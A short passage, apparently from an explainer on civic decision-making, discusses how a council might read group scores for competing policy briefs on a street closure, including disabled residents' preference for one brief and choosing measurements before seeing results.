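The spread of scores helps the council decide what to change. The separate scores show that disabled residents strongly prefer brief B, even though it tied with the corrected brief A when the three groups counted equally. That could lead an official to ask why and propose something like brief C, with access for permit holders. If some bus users opposed the change, the council would still have to decide whose objections should prevail.

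Measured results will arrive too late for the vote, but they can help the council decide whether to keep the closure after a trial and which AI to use for the next brief. As with the weights, the councillors should choose the measurements before they see the results.
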